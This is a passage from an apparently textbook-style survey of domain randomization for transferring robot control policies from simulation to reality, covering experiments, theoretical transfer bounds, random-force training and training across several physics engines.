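Peng and colleagues had done little to calibrate their simulator, so the real arm moved quite differently from the simulated one given the same commands. The table gives the share of real attempts in which the puck ended within 7 cm of its target.

| Policy | What varied in training | Real success | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | Everything | 89% | 28 |
| With memory | All but the mass of the arm's parts | 64% | 22 |
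| With memory | All but the puck's friction | 48% | 27 |
| With memory | All but the delay between actions | 29% | 17 |
| With memory | All but the sensor noise | 25% | 12 |
| Without memory | Everything | 67% | 12 |
| Without memory | Nothing | 0% | 10 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of randomization, since those policies have the same design. The samples are small, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference between 67% and 0%. Surprisingly, fixing the delay or leaving out the sensor noise did the most harm, more than fixing obvious physical properties such as the masses or the friction.

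Peng and colleagues also tested the best policy on a change they had not simulated. They attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which made it slide more easily, and the arm still succeeded in 91% of its attempts.

### A hand that turns a block

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) at OpenAI took on a harder problem, getting a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one random orientation after another without dropping it. They counted consecutive successes, up to 50. Besides physical properties and sensor noise, they simulated effects that the physics engine leaves out, such as slack in the motors, delayed actions, lost tracking markers and small random forces on the block. They then trained policies with some of these missing and tested each one ten times on the real hand.

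| Training | Median successes | Mean successes |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 | 18.8 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 3.5 |
| No added effects | 2 | 3.5 |
| No randomization | 0 | 1.1 |

The full version still did much worse in reality than in simulation, where its median was 50. Its ten real trials ranged from 1 success to 50, so the difference between the first two rows may be due to chance. The two policies that scored 2 did much worse, which suggests that varying the engine's own parameters isn't enough when the engine omits delays and slack.

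Andrychowicz and colleagues also withheld the readings of the hand's touch sensors from the policy, because these depend on such things as air pressure and are hard to simulate. Jakobi's method has the same goal of keeping the policy from relying on a feature that the simulator gets wrong, but removing the feature is simpler than randomizing it. In a brief test with a ball instead of a block, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row, perhaps because they had not varied the parameters for rolling.

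Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization and about 100 years with full randomization.

### Ranges that widen automatically

Andrychowicz and colleagues had tuned their ranges by hand, and the result turned out to depend on that particular setup. When Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy a year later, after changes to the hand and its simulator, the median fell from 13 successes to 2. They replaced hand tuning with automatic domain randomization, which adjusts the ranges during training:

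1. Start every range at zero width, at a value calibrated to the real robot.
2. Pick one parameter and fix it at the lower or upper end of its range. Draw the others at random from theirs.
3. Run the policy and record its successes. When enough runs have accumulated for that end of the range, average them.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, move that end outward by one step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inward.
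5. Alternate these tests with ordinary training inside the current ranges.

The policy always faces problems near the limit of its ability. When Akkaya and colleagues instead trained new policies on wide ranges from the start, the policies learned more slowly, and wider ranges slowed them further.

The next table compares policies on the block task. The simulated test used the hand-tuned ranges.

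| Policy | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic ranges, 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The two 14-day policies differ only in their ranges. The policy trained on manually tuned ranges did slightly better in simulation, on those same ranges, but much worse on the real robot hand. The automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide, by geometric mean over all the parameters. The longest run also used more computing power, so its lead can't be attributed to wider ranges alone.

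Some of these ranges went far beyond any real uncertainty. By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s², although the true value is known to be about 9.8. Akkaya and colleagues wanted too much variety for the policy to memorize a separate solution for each setting, so that it would have to use its memory to adapt as it acted.

The main demonstration was the Rubik's cube. An ordinary solving program chose the moves, and the robot hand had to carry them out. In each test the hand scrambled a solved cube, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. The full sequence required 43 successful steps, counting face rotations and flips of the whole cube, and half the sequence required 22.

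| Policy | How it sensed the cube's faces | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, about 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | Sensors in the cube | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Sensors in the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

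With ten trials per row, a 20% success rate means two completed sequences. Most scrambles need fewer rotations than this one, so the average scramble would be easier. Training used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, and the team also improved the simulator and changed the network during those months. The results show that a policy trained only in simulation could sometimes complete the sequence, but they don't show how much widening the randomization contributed.

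### Current use

Automatic widening is still used to train robot hands. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) trains simulated hands to turn a large cube in a 2023 task called DeXtreme. It widens the ranges for noise, delay and physical properties whenever the policy passes a success threshold. It measures learning by how far the ranges have widened as well as by the number of successes.

Randomization can also help a policy transfer to a different robot body. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) tested a policy on a simulated hand it had not trained on. Randomizing motor settings, object size and other properties raised the score from 80.1 to 85.7. The gain is modest compared with those on real hardware, perhaps because both hands were simulated.

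Simulated training for legged and humanoid robots also commonly varies ground friction, body mass, motor strength and delay, and adds random pushes. In an early example from 2015, Mordatch and colleagues planned a small humanoid's movements across an ensemble of simulated dynamics. According to Peng and colleagues, the real robot could then perform a variety of walking skills, but the planning was too slow to do while the robot moved.

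### Choosing the ranges

The simplest way to choose ranges is to pick them by judgment and then adjust them by trial and error on the robot. The ranges for the puck and the block show how much these choices can differ.

| Parameter | Pushing a puck | Turning a block |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the robot's parts | 0.25 to 4 times the default | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Joint damping | 0.2 to 20 times | 0.3 to 3 times |
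| Controller strength | 0.5 to 2 times | 0.75 to 1.5 times |
| Mass of the object | 0.1 to 0.4 kg | 0.5 to 1.5 times |

The block's ranges are narrower because Andrychowicz and colleagues calibrated them more carefully, centering many on measured values. The puck's wider ranges had to make up for poor calibration.

Even within fixed ranges, a policy learns more from some settings than from others. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a simulated moon lander whose engine strength varies from 8 to 20. Landing is harder with a weak engine, and a policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than one trained evenly on all of it.

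Usually nobody knows in advance which settings are hard, so Mehta and colleagues train a sampler to find them. The sampler proposes a setting, and the policy runs both there and in the default simulator. A separate network is trained to distinguish the two runs, and the sampler gets more reward when they are easier to tell apart. On the lander, the sampler chose evenly for the first 650,000 steps, moved to strong engines until the policy had learned to handle them, and then moved to weak ones. Mehta and colleagues report more consistent policies on small real robot arms too. The reward is only a proxy for difficulty, because a policy that correctly brakes earlier with a weak engine also behaves differently from usual.

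A third approach fits the ranges to real data. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018) updates the distribution after runs on the robot so that simulated states come to resemble the real ones. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, object that resemblance is only a proxy for what matters. They choose the distribution whose trained policy earns the highest real return:

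max over ρ of J_real(π_ρ), where π_ρ is the policy with the best average return under ρ.

They tested this with two physics simulators, training in DART and treating MuJoCo as reality. The optimized distribution raised the return by an average of 102% for a hopper and 80% for a walker, compared with a default distribution. The default gave every parameter a variance of 1, regardless of its natural scale, so part of the gain may reflect a poor starting point. The method also requires a lot of training and testing, because judging each candidate distribution means training a policy in it and then trying that policy in the target system.

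### How wide the ranges should be

A narrow range of simulator parameters may exclude the real value, but widening the range can make the policy too conservative. Suppose a fast gait scores 10 when floor friction is above 0.4 and −20 when it is lower, because the robot falls. A slow gait scores 6 on any floor. If training draws friction evenly from 0.45 to 0.55, the policy learns the fast gait, and the robot falls if the real value is 0.3. If training draws it evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, the fast gait works in two-thirds of the settings and averages 0, so the policy learns the slow gait. On a real floor with friction 0.5, the slow gait then scores 4 points less than the fast one would have.

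Measuring the floor would help in either case. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares measuring the target system with widening the parameter ranges. The target is a simulated pendulum with a hidden mass of 2.0 and length of 1.5, while the engineer's initial guess is 1.0 for both. Rizvi and Tomar record between 0 and 50 runs of the target, estimate the two parameters from the noisy recordings, and train a policy with values up to 50% above or below the estimate. They repeat training ten times for each combination of recording count and range width. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

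| Center of the training range | Width | Return on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | None | −771 |
| Initial guess | ±50% | −764 |
| No estimate, every value from 0.3 to 3.0 | Full range | −749 |
| Estimate from 5 recordings | None | About −420 |
| Estimate from 10 recordings | None | −344 |
| Estimate from 50 recordings | None | −337 |
| Estimate from 50 recordings | ±50% | About −516 |

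Ten recordings closed nearly all the gap. Once any recordings were available, adding randomization width never helped, and even ±20% made results slightly worse. The fit did not need to be very exact. After 50 recordings, the estimates' average error was still 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess.

The third row counts most against domain randomization. The range in that row includes the true pendulum, so it meets even the strictest condition for coverage, yet the policy did no better than one trained on the wrong guess. Rizvi and Tomar's explanation is that a single policy for all plausible pendulums is mediocre on each of them. Optimizing average performance doesn't rule this out, because a policy can do well on average and still do poorly on the real system.

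Other causes may have added to the loss. Every policy trained for 75,000 steps, however wide the randomization range, whereas OpenAI's robot hand needed about thirty times more experience with randomization than without it. The widest ranges also include pendulums that the motor can barely control. The policies presumably had no memory, so they couldn't infer a pendulum's parameters from its earlier motion.

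A wider range did significantly improve the return in one variation of the test, where the target was much further from the initial guess and there were no recordings. It helped because only the wide range came near the target.

The pendulum experiment also leaves out the kind of error for which robotics researchers often use randomization. The training simulator has the same equations as the target, so the right mass and length make it exact, but no choice of those two values would make up for slack gears or a delayed motor. Rizvi and Tomar cite an earlier study by Valassakis and colleagues in which simply applying random forces during training competed well with adapting to the real system, and they attribute the different result to this kind of mismatch. They advise measuring whatever can be measured and randomizing the rest. OpenAI's teams had done much the same, calibrating their simulated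 hand before they randomized it.

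## When domain randomization provably carries over to reality

In Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum test, the policy trained on the widest range did no better than one trained on a wrong guess, even though that range included the true pendulum. Coverage alone therefore does not guarantee transfer. In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) work out what else is needed. The main addition is memory, which lets a policy identify during the task which simulator reality resembles.

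### A hidden simulator in every episode

Chen and colleagues start with M simulators that share the same states, actions and rewards but differ in their transition probabilities. Each episode lasts H steps, and each step gives an undiscounted reward between 0 and 1. One simulator is an exact copy of reality, which is the strictest form of coverage, but nobody knows which one. Each training episode uses a simulator chosen uniformly at random, and the policy is never told which. This setup is called a latent Markov decision process because the simulator's identity is hidden.

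As before, domain randomization seeks the policy with the highest average return, here called π_DR. It may base each action on the whole history of the episode. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. They measure success by the sim-to-real gap,

gap(π) = J_real(best policy for reality) − J_real(π).

The gap can't exceed H, which would mean losing every reward. If the gap grows more slowly than H, the loss per step shrinks toward zero as tasks get longer.

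*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar, 2021) shows that this history matters even if the policy sees the full state, because the state alone may not reveal which environment the policy is in. A puck in the same position needs a harder push on a rough table than on a smooth one, and only its response to earlier pushes reveals which table it is on.

### How large the gap can be

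The bounds require mistakes to be reversible, meaning that in every simulator, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. The table gives the bounds up to constant factors, where S is the number of states.

| Set of simulators | Bound on the gap of π_DR |
|---|---|
| M simulators, every two separated by δ | D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| M simulators, no separation | D √(M³ H log(MH)) |
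| Infinitely many simulators | D √(d H log(HN)) / ν + Lε |

Two simulators are separated by δ if, for at least one state and action, their next-state probabilities differ by a total of at least δ. With this separation, the gap grows only with the cube of log H. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) tighten this to a single factor of log H in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*.

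Without separation, the gap grows roughly with the square root of H, and no policy can do fundamentally better. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy with memory, there is a set of M simulators, one of them real, in which its gap is at least of order √(DMH). To see why, suppose each simulator is a slot machine with M arms that all pay 1/2 on average, except for one that pays about √(M/H) more, and each simulator has a different best arm. Finding the best arm takes about as long as the whole episode, so the policy loses about √(M/H) per step, or √(MH) in total.

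These results describe how the gap grows but give little indication of its size in a real task. With ten simulators and δ = 0.1, M³/δ⁴ is 10 million, before counting D and the logarithms. Without separation, the bound for M = 10 and D = 10 falls below the trivial limit of H only after about 100,000 steps, even with a constant of 1 and the logarithm ignored. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on M and δ may not be tight.

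For an infinite set, ν is the probability that a random draw lands within a distance ε of reality, and L measures how quickly the policy's return changes with that distance. d and N describe how varied the set is. The bound divides by ν, so it can become useless when ν is very small. Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters for their robot arm. If a close draw had to put every parameter in the correct half of its range, the probability would be 2⁻⁹⁵, or about 1 in 40 billion billion billion. Many of those parameters probably have little effect on the return, so a draw can be close in practice without matching them all. Still, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) object in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* that continuous problems rarely offer a reasonable chance of a close draw.

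### Why the best average policy cannot be far behind

The proof doesn't need to describe what π_DR does. It compares π_DR with a simpler policy that someone could write down.

If some policy has a gap of at most C in every one of the M simulators, its average gap is also at most C. π_DR has the highest average return, so its average gap is at most C too, and its M gaps add up to at most MC. No gap can be negative, so none can exceed MC, including the one in reality. With ten simulators and C = 5, the real gap is at most 50. The factor M covers the worst case, in which π_DR is optimal in nine simulators and its whole loss occurs in the real one.

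It remains to find a policy with a small C. If the simulators are separated, the policy can identify the real one and then act on it:

1. Take two candidate simulators and find the state and action for which their predictions differ most.
2. Go to that state. The policy doesn't know which route works, so it follows each candidate's fastest route for up to 2D steps, one after another. The real simulator's route takes at most D steps on average, so it arrives within 2D steps at least half the time.
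3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with the same pair until the action has produced enough observations, then discard the candidate that makes those observations less likely.
4. Continue with another pair until one candidate is left, and follow the best policy for that simulator until the episode ends.

The number of observations needed grows only with powers of log H, and each testing step loses at most 1 in reward, so a long episode leaves plenty of time to benefit from the result.

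Without separation, two simulators may be too similar to tell apart. The comparison policy then acts on the most optimistic candidate, the one that predicts the highest average reward. If the policy earns that reward, it loses nothing, even if the candidate is wrong. If the observations differ too much from the candidate's predictions, the policy discards it and moves to the next most optimistic one. The total loss is of order D√(MH log(MH)), and multiplying by M gives the bound in the table. Optimism hurt learning in the experiments by Pacchiano and colleagues, where the most inaccurate networks predicted the highest rewards. Here the set contains an exact model, which the policy is very unlikely to discard.

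The proof shows only that π_DR loses at most M times as much as a policy that runs tests. It doesn't establish whether π_DR itself runs any.

### Where the guarantee fails

Chen and colleagues remark that a policy without memory cannot identify its simulator and must, in the worst case, lose an amount proportional to H. Grand-Clément's example confirms this with two actions whose rewards are reversed between two simulators. A policy without memory loses at least half the available reward in one of the simulators, but a policy that remembers its first reward loses at most 1.

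Memory doesn't help if the first mistake is permanent. In a counterexample by Chen and colleagues, the agent starts in front of M doors and can't come back after choosing one. It earns 1 at every step behind one door and nothing behind the others. The good door is different in each simulator, and nothing the agent sees beforehand reveals which it is. With ten doors, a random choice is wrong 90% of the time, and a wrong choice loses almost the entire return. No training method could do better on average, because the agent can't find out which door is good until it has chosen.

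In the remaining counterexample, the simulator that matches reality is too unlike the others. There are 405 simulators, two arms and H = 100 pulls. The first arm has an average reward of 1/2 in every simulator. The second arm's average reward is at least 1/4 lower than the first's in 404 of the simulators, and its reward is 1 in the last. Trying the second arm once loses at least 101 in total across the 404 ordinary simulators and can gain at most 50 in the unusual one, so the policy with the best average return across simulators never tries it. If the unusual simulator matches reality, that policy earns 50 out of a possible 100, even though the set contains reality exactly and a single pull of the second arm could have been very informative.

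The average rule causes this last failure, and minimizing the largest regret avoids it. If the payouts are fixed, a policy that tries the second arm once and then picks the better arm loses less than 1/2 in every simulator. Hu and colleagues analyze policies that minimize the largest gap over the whole set, for linear systems with noisy observations. If some policy has a gap of at most C everywhere, the policy that minimizes the largest gap does too, and the bound isn't multiplied by M or divided by ν. Their bound on the gap grows with the square root of H, times a factor for the complexity of the set, and they prove a nearly matching lower bound. They still assume that reality is in the set and that training finds the minimizing policy, though finding it is usually harder than maximizing an average.

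### Control rules with and without memory

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A system's state x is a single number, the controller adds a correction u, and

next x = a·x + u,

where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, any deviation grows by 10% per step. A fixed feedback rule sets u = k·x, which makes the next state (a + k)·x, and the deviation shrinks only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1, k must be between −2.1 and −0.1. For a = −1.1, it must be between 0.1 and 2.1. No k satisfies both conditions, so no fixed rule of this kind stabilizes both systems.

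The rule u = −0.21 × (previous x) stabilizes the system for both a = 1.1 and a = −1.1. Starting from a deviation of 1, with a previous value of 0, the next states are 1.1, 1.00, 0.87 and 0.75 if a = 1.1, and −1.1, 1.00, −0.87 and 0.75 if a = −1.1. The rule works without calculating a because it uses the previous state. When a is positive, successive states have the same sign, so the correction opposes the current state. When a is negative, the signs alternate, so the correction has the same sign as the current state, which reduces the next deviation in that system.

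In another example by Fujinami and colleagues, the next state is x + b·u plus random noise, and b is either 1.1 or −1.1. No linear rule stabilizes both systems, however much memory it has. A nonlinear rule could presumably push a few times, see which way the state moves, and choose its direction from that. Unlike a, which affects the state even when the controller does nothing, b affects it only when the controller pushes, so the policy would have to act to learn b.

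Fujinami and colleagues also trained linear rules on ten simulated pendulums, with masses and lengths drawn from 0.5 to 5.0. Their algorithm starts with a rule that uses only the current state and adds one past state whenever progress stalls. Performance improved substantially only once the rule used five states. Their proof that training finds the best rule for a given memory length applies only if the systems are similar enough, and it requires more similarity for longer memories. They acknowledge that this doesn't reflect the benefit of longer memory in their own examples. For three or more systems, no general algorithm can determine how much memory is enough.

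### One plan for every model, or a test of which model is real

These results separate two kinds of protection. A robust plan does acceptably in every model without finding out which is right, like the slow gait that scored 6 on any floor. A testing policy uses the early part of the task to narrow down which model is right. It might start with a few slow steps, measure how much the feet slip, and switch to the fast gait if the slip suggests friction is above 0.4. It would then score close to 10 on a floor with good grip and close to 6 on a slippery one.

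The test can be explicit, as in methods described in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), where a second network estimates the physical parameters and passes the estimate to the policy. The test can also be implicit, when a network with memory learns to respond differently after different histories. In Peng and colleagues' puck experiment, the policy with memory did better than the one without, which fits this account, although memory may have helped in other ways, such as averaging out sensor noise.

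A worst-case score is a lower bound on the return, while the transfer bounds limit how much return the policy loses compared with the best policy for reality. The transfer bounds allow large losses early on because they assume that every mistake is reversible. That assumption fails if the robot breaks its leg while testing the floor with the fast gait. *SPiDR* (2025), which presents a method for safe transfer, likewise notes that training on the average over simulators doesn't guarantee safety in the real system.

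Testing also reduces a weakness of the regret rule. In the three-plan example, one model's inflated prediction of 20 made that rule choose plan B. A policy with memory could try B once, earn 1 and switch to another plan, if B does no lasting damage.

### Using recordings before training

A designer with recordings from the real system can do some of the identification in advance. Offline domain randomization, the method Fickinger and colleagues study, chooses the distribution p over physical parameters ξ that maximizes

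sum over recorded transitions of log [ average over ξ drawn from p of P_ξ(s′ | s, a) ],

where P_ξ(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the simulator with parameters ξ gives to the recorded next state. They use a bell-shaped distribution with an adjustable center and spread, then train the policy on simulators drawn from it.

They prove that as the recordings accumulate, the center of the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters and its spread converges to zero. The proof assumes that the set of simulators includes one that matches reality, and that only the true parameters can reproduce the recorded behavior. Fitting the distribution also tightens the bound on the gap. The factor M in the earlier proof is 1 divided by the probability of drawing the simulator that matches reality, so if the fitted distribution gives that simulator a probability of at least one half, the gap is at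 most 2C instead of MC.

In the limit, then, the method stops randomizing and becomes ordinary measurement, which agrees with Rizvi and Tomar's advice to measure whatever can be measured. The danger is in parameters that the recordings don't reveal. If the robot never touched the puck, every value of the puck's friction fits the recordings equally well. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the estimate then approaches the set of distributions that fit the data, but not any particular one. The objective doesn't favor a wide distribution over a narrow one centered on the wrong friction, so a designer would have to keep the range wide for such parameters on purpose.

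### When reality is not in the set

Every guarantee so far assumes that one simulator is exactly right, or that draws very close to reality are likely. Fickinger and colleagues also consider what happens otherwise. The fitted distribution then converges to whichever one predicts the recordings best, and for a policy trained in the resulting blend of simulators, their proof gives

gap in reality ≤ gap in the blend + 2H²Δ,

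where Δ is the largest difference between the blend's and reality's probabilities for the same event at the next step. With Δ = 0.01, the added term is 2 out of a possible 10 for a task of 10 steps. For 100 steps it is 200, twice the largest possible loss. More recordings can't remove it, because no distribution over the available simulators matches reality. Moreover, the fit minimizes error on the recorded states, while Δ depends on the largest error anywhere, including states that only the optimized policy would visit.

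A policy that identifies its simulator during the task faces a similar problem. The elimination procedure always ends with one candidate, even if that candidate is wrong, and then follows the best policy for it. The robot is then again following a policy optimized for a single simulator, which may be the nearest wrong candidate, and may rely on that simulator's quirks. This is an inference from how the procedure works, not an experimental result, and a trained network may commit less firmly to one candidate. Peng and colleagues' arm coped with an altered puck, so a modest departure from the simulated conditions need not cause failure.

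This could happen with the three plans. Suppose a policy can try one plan after another, and plan C earns 8.8 instead of 7. Model 1 predicted 9, closer than the other two models, and it predicts its highest return, 12, for plan B. The policy therefore switches to B and earns 1. It can then reject Model 1, but only if it is still able to continue after the failure.

Detecting that something is wrong also doesn't determine what the policy should do next. If reality contradicts every simulator, the optimistic procedure eventually drops all its candidates and has no rule for how to continue. A trained network still outputs an action, but the training objective doesn't directly constrain that action, because a history that no simulator can generate never occurs in training.

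## Randomizing across physics engines and under safety constraints

Randomizing mass or friction changes the inputs to a physics engine, the program that computes how simulated objects move, but not the calculations it performs. Even very wide parameter ranges may therefore fail to cover how real objects behave. Engineers have tried two remedies, adding random forces to the simulation and training one policy in several engines. If the robot must also stay within a safety limit, they can penalize actions whose results differ between simulators.

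### What parameter randomization leaves fixed

A physics engine advances a simulation in steps of a few milliseconds. At each step it detects which objects touch, computes the contact and motor forces, and updates every position and speed. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolySim* that all randomized copies of a simulator share the same contact solver, time integrator and actuator model. An error in any of these appears in every copy, so sampling more copies doesn't expose it.

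*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2026) traces one such error in PhysX, Nvidia's physics engine. A simulated robot puts a can in a basket and lets go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s and it flies out. A fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection causes it to report an overlap of about 2 cm between the can and the basket wall when the two don't touch. PhysX then removes the whole overlap in a single step. MuJoCo treats contact as slightly soft and removes an overlap over several steps.

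To compare the engines, Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 positions, without a robot.

| Engine and setting | Cans thrown out |
|---|---|
| PhysX, original settings | 91% |
| PhysX, can ten times as heavy | 90% |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% |
| MuJoCo, default settings | 5% |
| MuJoCo, faster contact response | 42% |

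Randomizing the can's mass would produce the same launch in nearly every copy. But limiting the separation speed prevents the launch completely, so whether an error counts as structural depends partly on which settings the engineer knows to vary. With a corrected threshold, one policy succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts, up from 89. Here the error only made the policy fail more often, but an optimizer rewarded for throwing objects far could learn to trigger it.

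The length of the time step matters too. *PhySA* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) retrained a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo with a coarser physics step of 1/60 of a second. Its measured joint acceleration rose almost fivefold, which the paper attributes to brief contact spikes that finer steps average out. The same parameter value can also have different effects in two engines. *SKooP* (2026) trains a legged robot in Isaac Gym, an Nvidia simulator that sets the rotor inertia of the motors to zero by default, but the same value causes failure in MuJoCo.

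But structural error does not always prevent transfer. In *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026), policies trained in Isaac Gym with randomized parameters cleared obstacles in over 90% of attempts on a real excavator. They did equally well in a second simulator with a more accurate soil model. Policies trained without the main randomization succeeded in less than 20% of attempts. Perhaps the task depends only on features of digging that the training simulator gets roughly right.

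### Random forces

Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, studied a simple way to represent errors that no parameter covers. They keep the simulator's parameters fixed and add a random force to each moving part at every time step:

mass × acceleration = motor forces + contact forces + other modeled forces + random force.

As in RARL, the forces stand in for errors in the physics. With a wide enough range, they can reproduce any single step of the real motion. They are much less likely to reproduce a persistent error. A table with more friction than expected resists the puck at every step, while ten independent random forces in a row all point the same way along a line only about once in 500 sequences. (The trained opponent in RARL can keep pushing in one direction.)

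Valassakis and colleagues tested the method on a real seven-joint arm in three tasks: reaching a point, pushing a puck to a target, and tilting a plate so that a puck slid to a target. The table gives results for policies without memory.

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Puck fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 19% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| Random parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
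| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% | 57% |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delays | 71% | 38% | 0% | 14% |

Reaching and pushing had 21 attempts per policy and sliding had 7, so the 14% for sliding is a single success. The detailed results had no overall winner, so the researchers are more cautious than the table suggests and claim only that random forces did no worse than random parameters and were far easier to set up. Random forces needed 7 to 13 ranges, which took a few hours to tune, while random parameters needed 31 to 67 and several days. The researchers limited the tuning on purpose, so a team with months to adjust its ranges might rank the methods differently.

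Policies with memory mostly did worse. With random parameters, for example, adding memory cut success at reaching from 62% to 14%. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that episodes of six to eight seconds were too short for the policy to learn about the system, or that the networks needed more tuning. Short episodes can't be the whole explanation, because the policy with memory did better in Peng and colleagues' puck experiment, where episodes lasted only about four seconds. For policies trained with random forces, a simpler explanation is that the forces at one step don't help predict those at the next, so there is nothing lasting to identify.

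### Training in several engines

The idea of combining engines predates deep learning in robotics. In *Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (2009), Boeing tested thirteen physics engines and found that none performed adequately in every respect. Controllers evolved across several simulators outperformed those from earlier approaches for a two-legged robot and an underwater vehicle. In *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap* (2012), Boeing and Bräunl likewise ran each candidate controller in several engines at the same time and combined the results into its score. The differences between the engines provide the variation.

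A second engine can also serve as a filter. Eaton (2016), in *Bridging the Reality Gap*, evolved kicks for a small humanoid in one simulator, then tried ten of them in another and on the real robot. Five were stable in the second simulator, and four of these were stable in reality. None of the other five was fully stable on the robot. The sample is small, but screening with the second simulator would have ruled out some bad kicks that could have damaged the hardware.

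Lei and colleagues' PolySim trains one neural network policy in several physics engines at once. Each engine runs in its own process, and a software router translates units, joint limits and contact settings so that the policy receives the same kind of observation from each. The engines still solve contacts and advance time differently.

Lei and colleagues trained policies in IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis, without randomizing parameters, and kept MuJoCo for testing. In their main test, a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid imitated 14 recorded human motions. An attempt failed if the average position error of the robot's body parts ever exceeded half a meter. An asterisk marks an engine used in training.

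| Trained in | Success in IsaacGym | Success in IsaacSim | Success in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| IsaacGym | 100%* | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7%* | 3.6% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100%* | 10.0% |
| All three | 92.9%* | 100%* | 56.4% |

A policy can depend strongly on the engine it was trained in. In the single-engine rows, the policy trained in IsaacGym succeeded in every attempt there but in only 32.1% of attempts in IsaacSim, even though Nvidia makes both simulators.

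Combining all three engines raises the success rate in MuJoCo by 6.4 percentage points over IsaacGym, the best single engine. Lei and colleagues emphasize the 52.8-point improvement over IsaacSim, the worst. The success rates are all multiples of 1/140, which suggests ten attempts at each motion. If so, the 6.4-point gain amounts to nine more successes out of 140 attempts. The table omits the spread between training runs, so we can't tell whether a difference of that size could be chance.

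Adding an engine doesn't always help. IsaacSim and Genesis together did slightly worse in MuJoCo than Genesis alone, but much better in IsaacGym than either engine separately, so the benefit depends on which engines are in the set and where the policy is run. A stronger argument for using all three is that nobody knows in advance which one to choose, and choosing IsaacSim alone would have given 3.6%.

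Most engineers would also randomize parameters, but Lei and colleagues compared their method with parameter randomization for only one motion. When tested in MuJoCo, policies trained with random parameters in either IsaacGym or IsaacSim succeeded in 10% of attempts. Policies trained in both engines without random parameters also succeeded in 10%, and those trained in all three engines succeeded in 100%.

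Training in one engine after another was less effective. On five motions, policies trained this way succeeded less often in MuJoCo than policies trained in a single engine, and they forgot skills they had learned in earlier engines. Forgetting matters less if the last engine is the most trustworthy. In *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a robot learns behaviors in IsaacLab and then trains to imitate them in a MuJoCo model that engineers have matched to the hardware. The resulting policy runs on the real robot without further training.

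Lei and colleagues also ran their policies on a real G1. They had trained these policies in several combinations of engines with randomized parameters, and all of them worked without further training. But they didn't test a policy trained in a single engine, so the results can't show whether the additional engines made a difference.

### What the PolySim theorem assumes

*PolySim* also presents a proof that a blend of engines has a smaller sim-to-real gap than any single engine. Here the gap means the largest difference, over all policies, between simulated and real return, rather than the return lost in reality. For engine i,

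gap_i ≤ γL/(1 − γ) × Δ_i,

where Δ_i is the largest distance, over all states and actions, between the engine's distribution of next states and the real one. L limits how quickly the return can change between nearby states. The blend draws each next state from engine i with a fixed probability w_i.

The proof assumes that reality is strictly closer to some blend than to any single engine. Suppose two engines predict that a box slides 1.0 and 1.2 meters, and it actually slides 1.1. An equal blend predicts each value half the time, so its average error is 0.1 meters, the same as each engine's. Whenever the real outcome isn't random, the blend's error in a given situation is the weighted average of the engines' errors, so it can't be smaller than the best engine's.

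Blending can still reduce the largest error over all situations if the engines are wrong in different situations. Suppose one engine is exact on carpet and off by 0.2 meters on tile, and the other is exact on tile and off by 0.2 meters on carpet. Each has a Δ of 0.2, and an equal blend has a Δ of 0.1. If both are off by 0.2 on tile, blending doesn't reduce Δ. The result also applies only to the best weights, and finding those would require real data.

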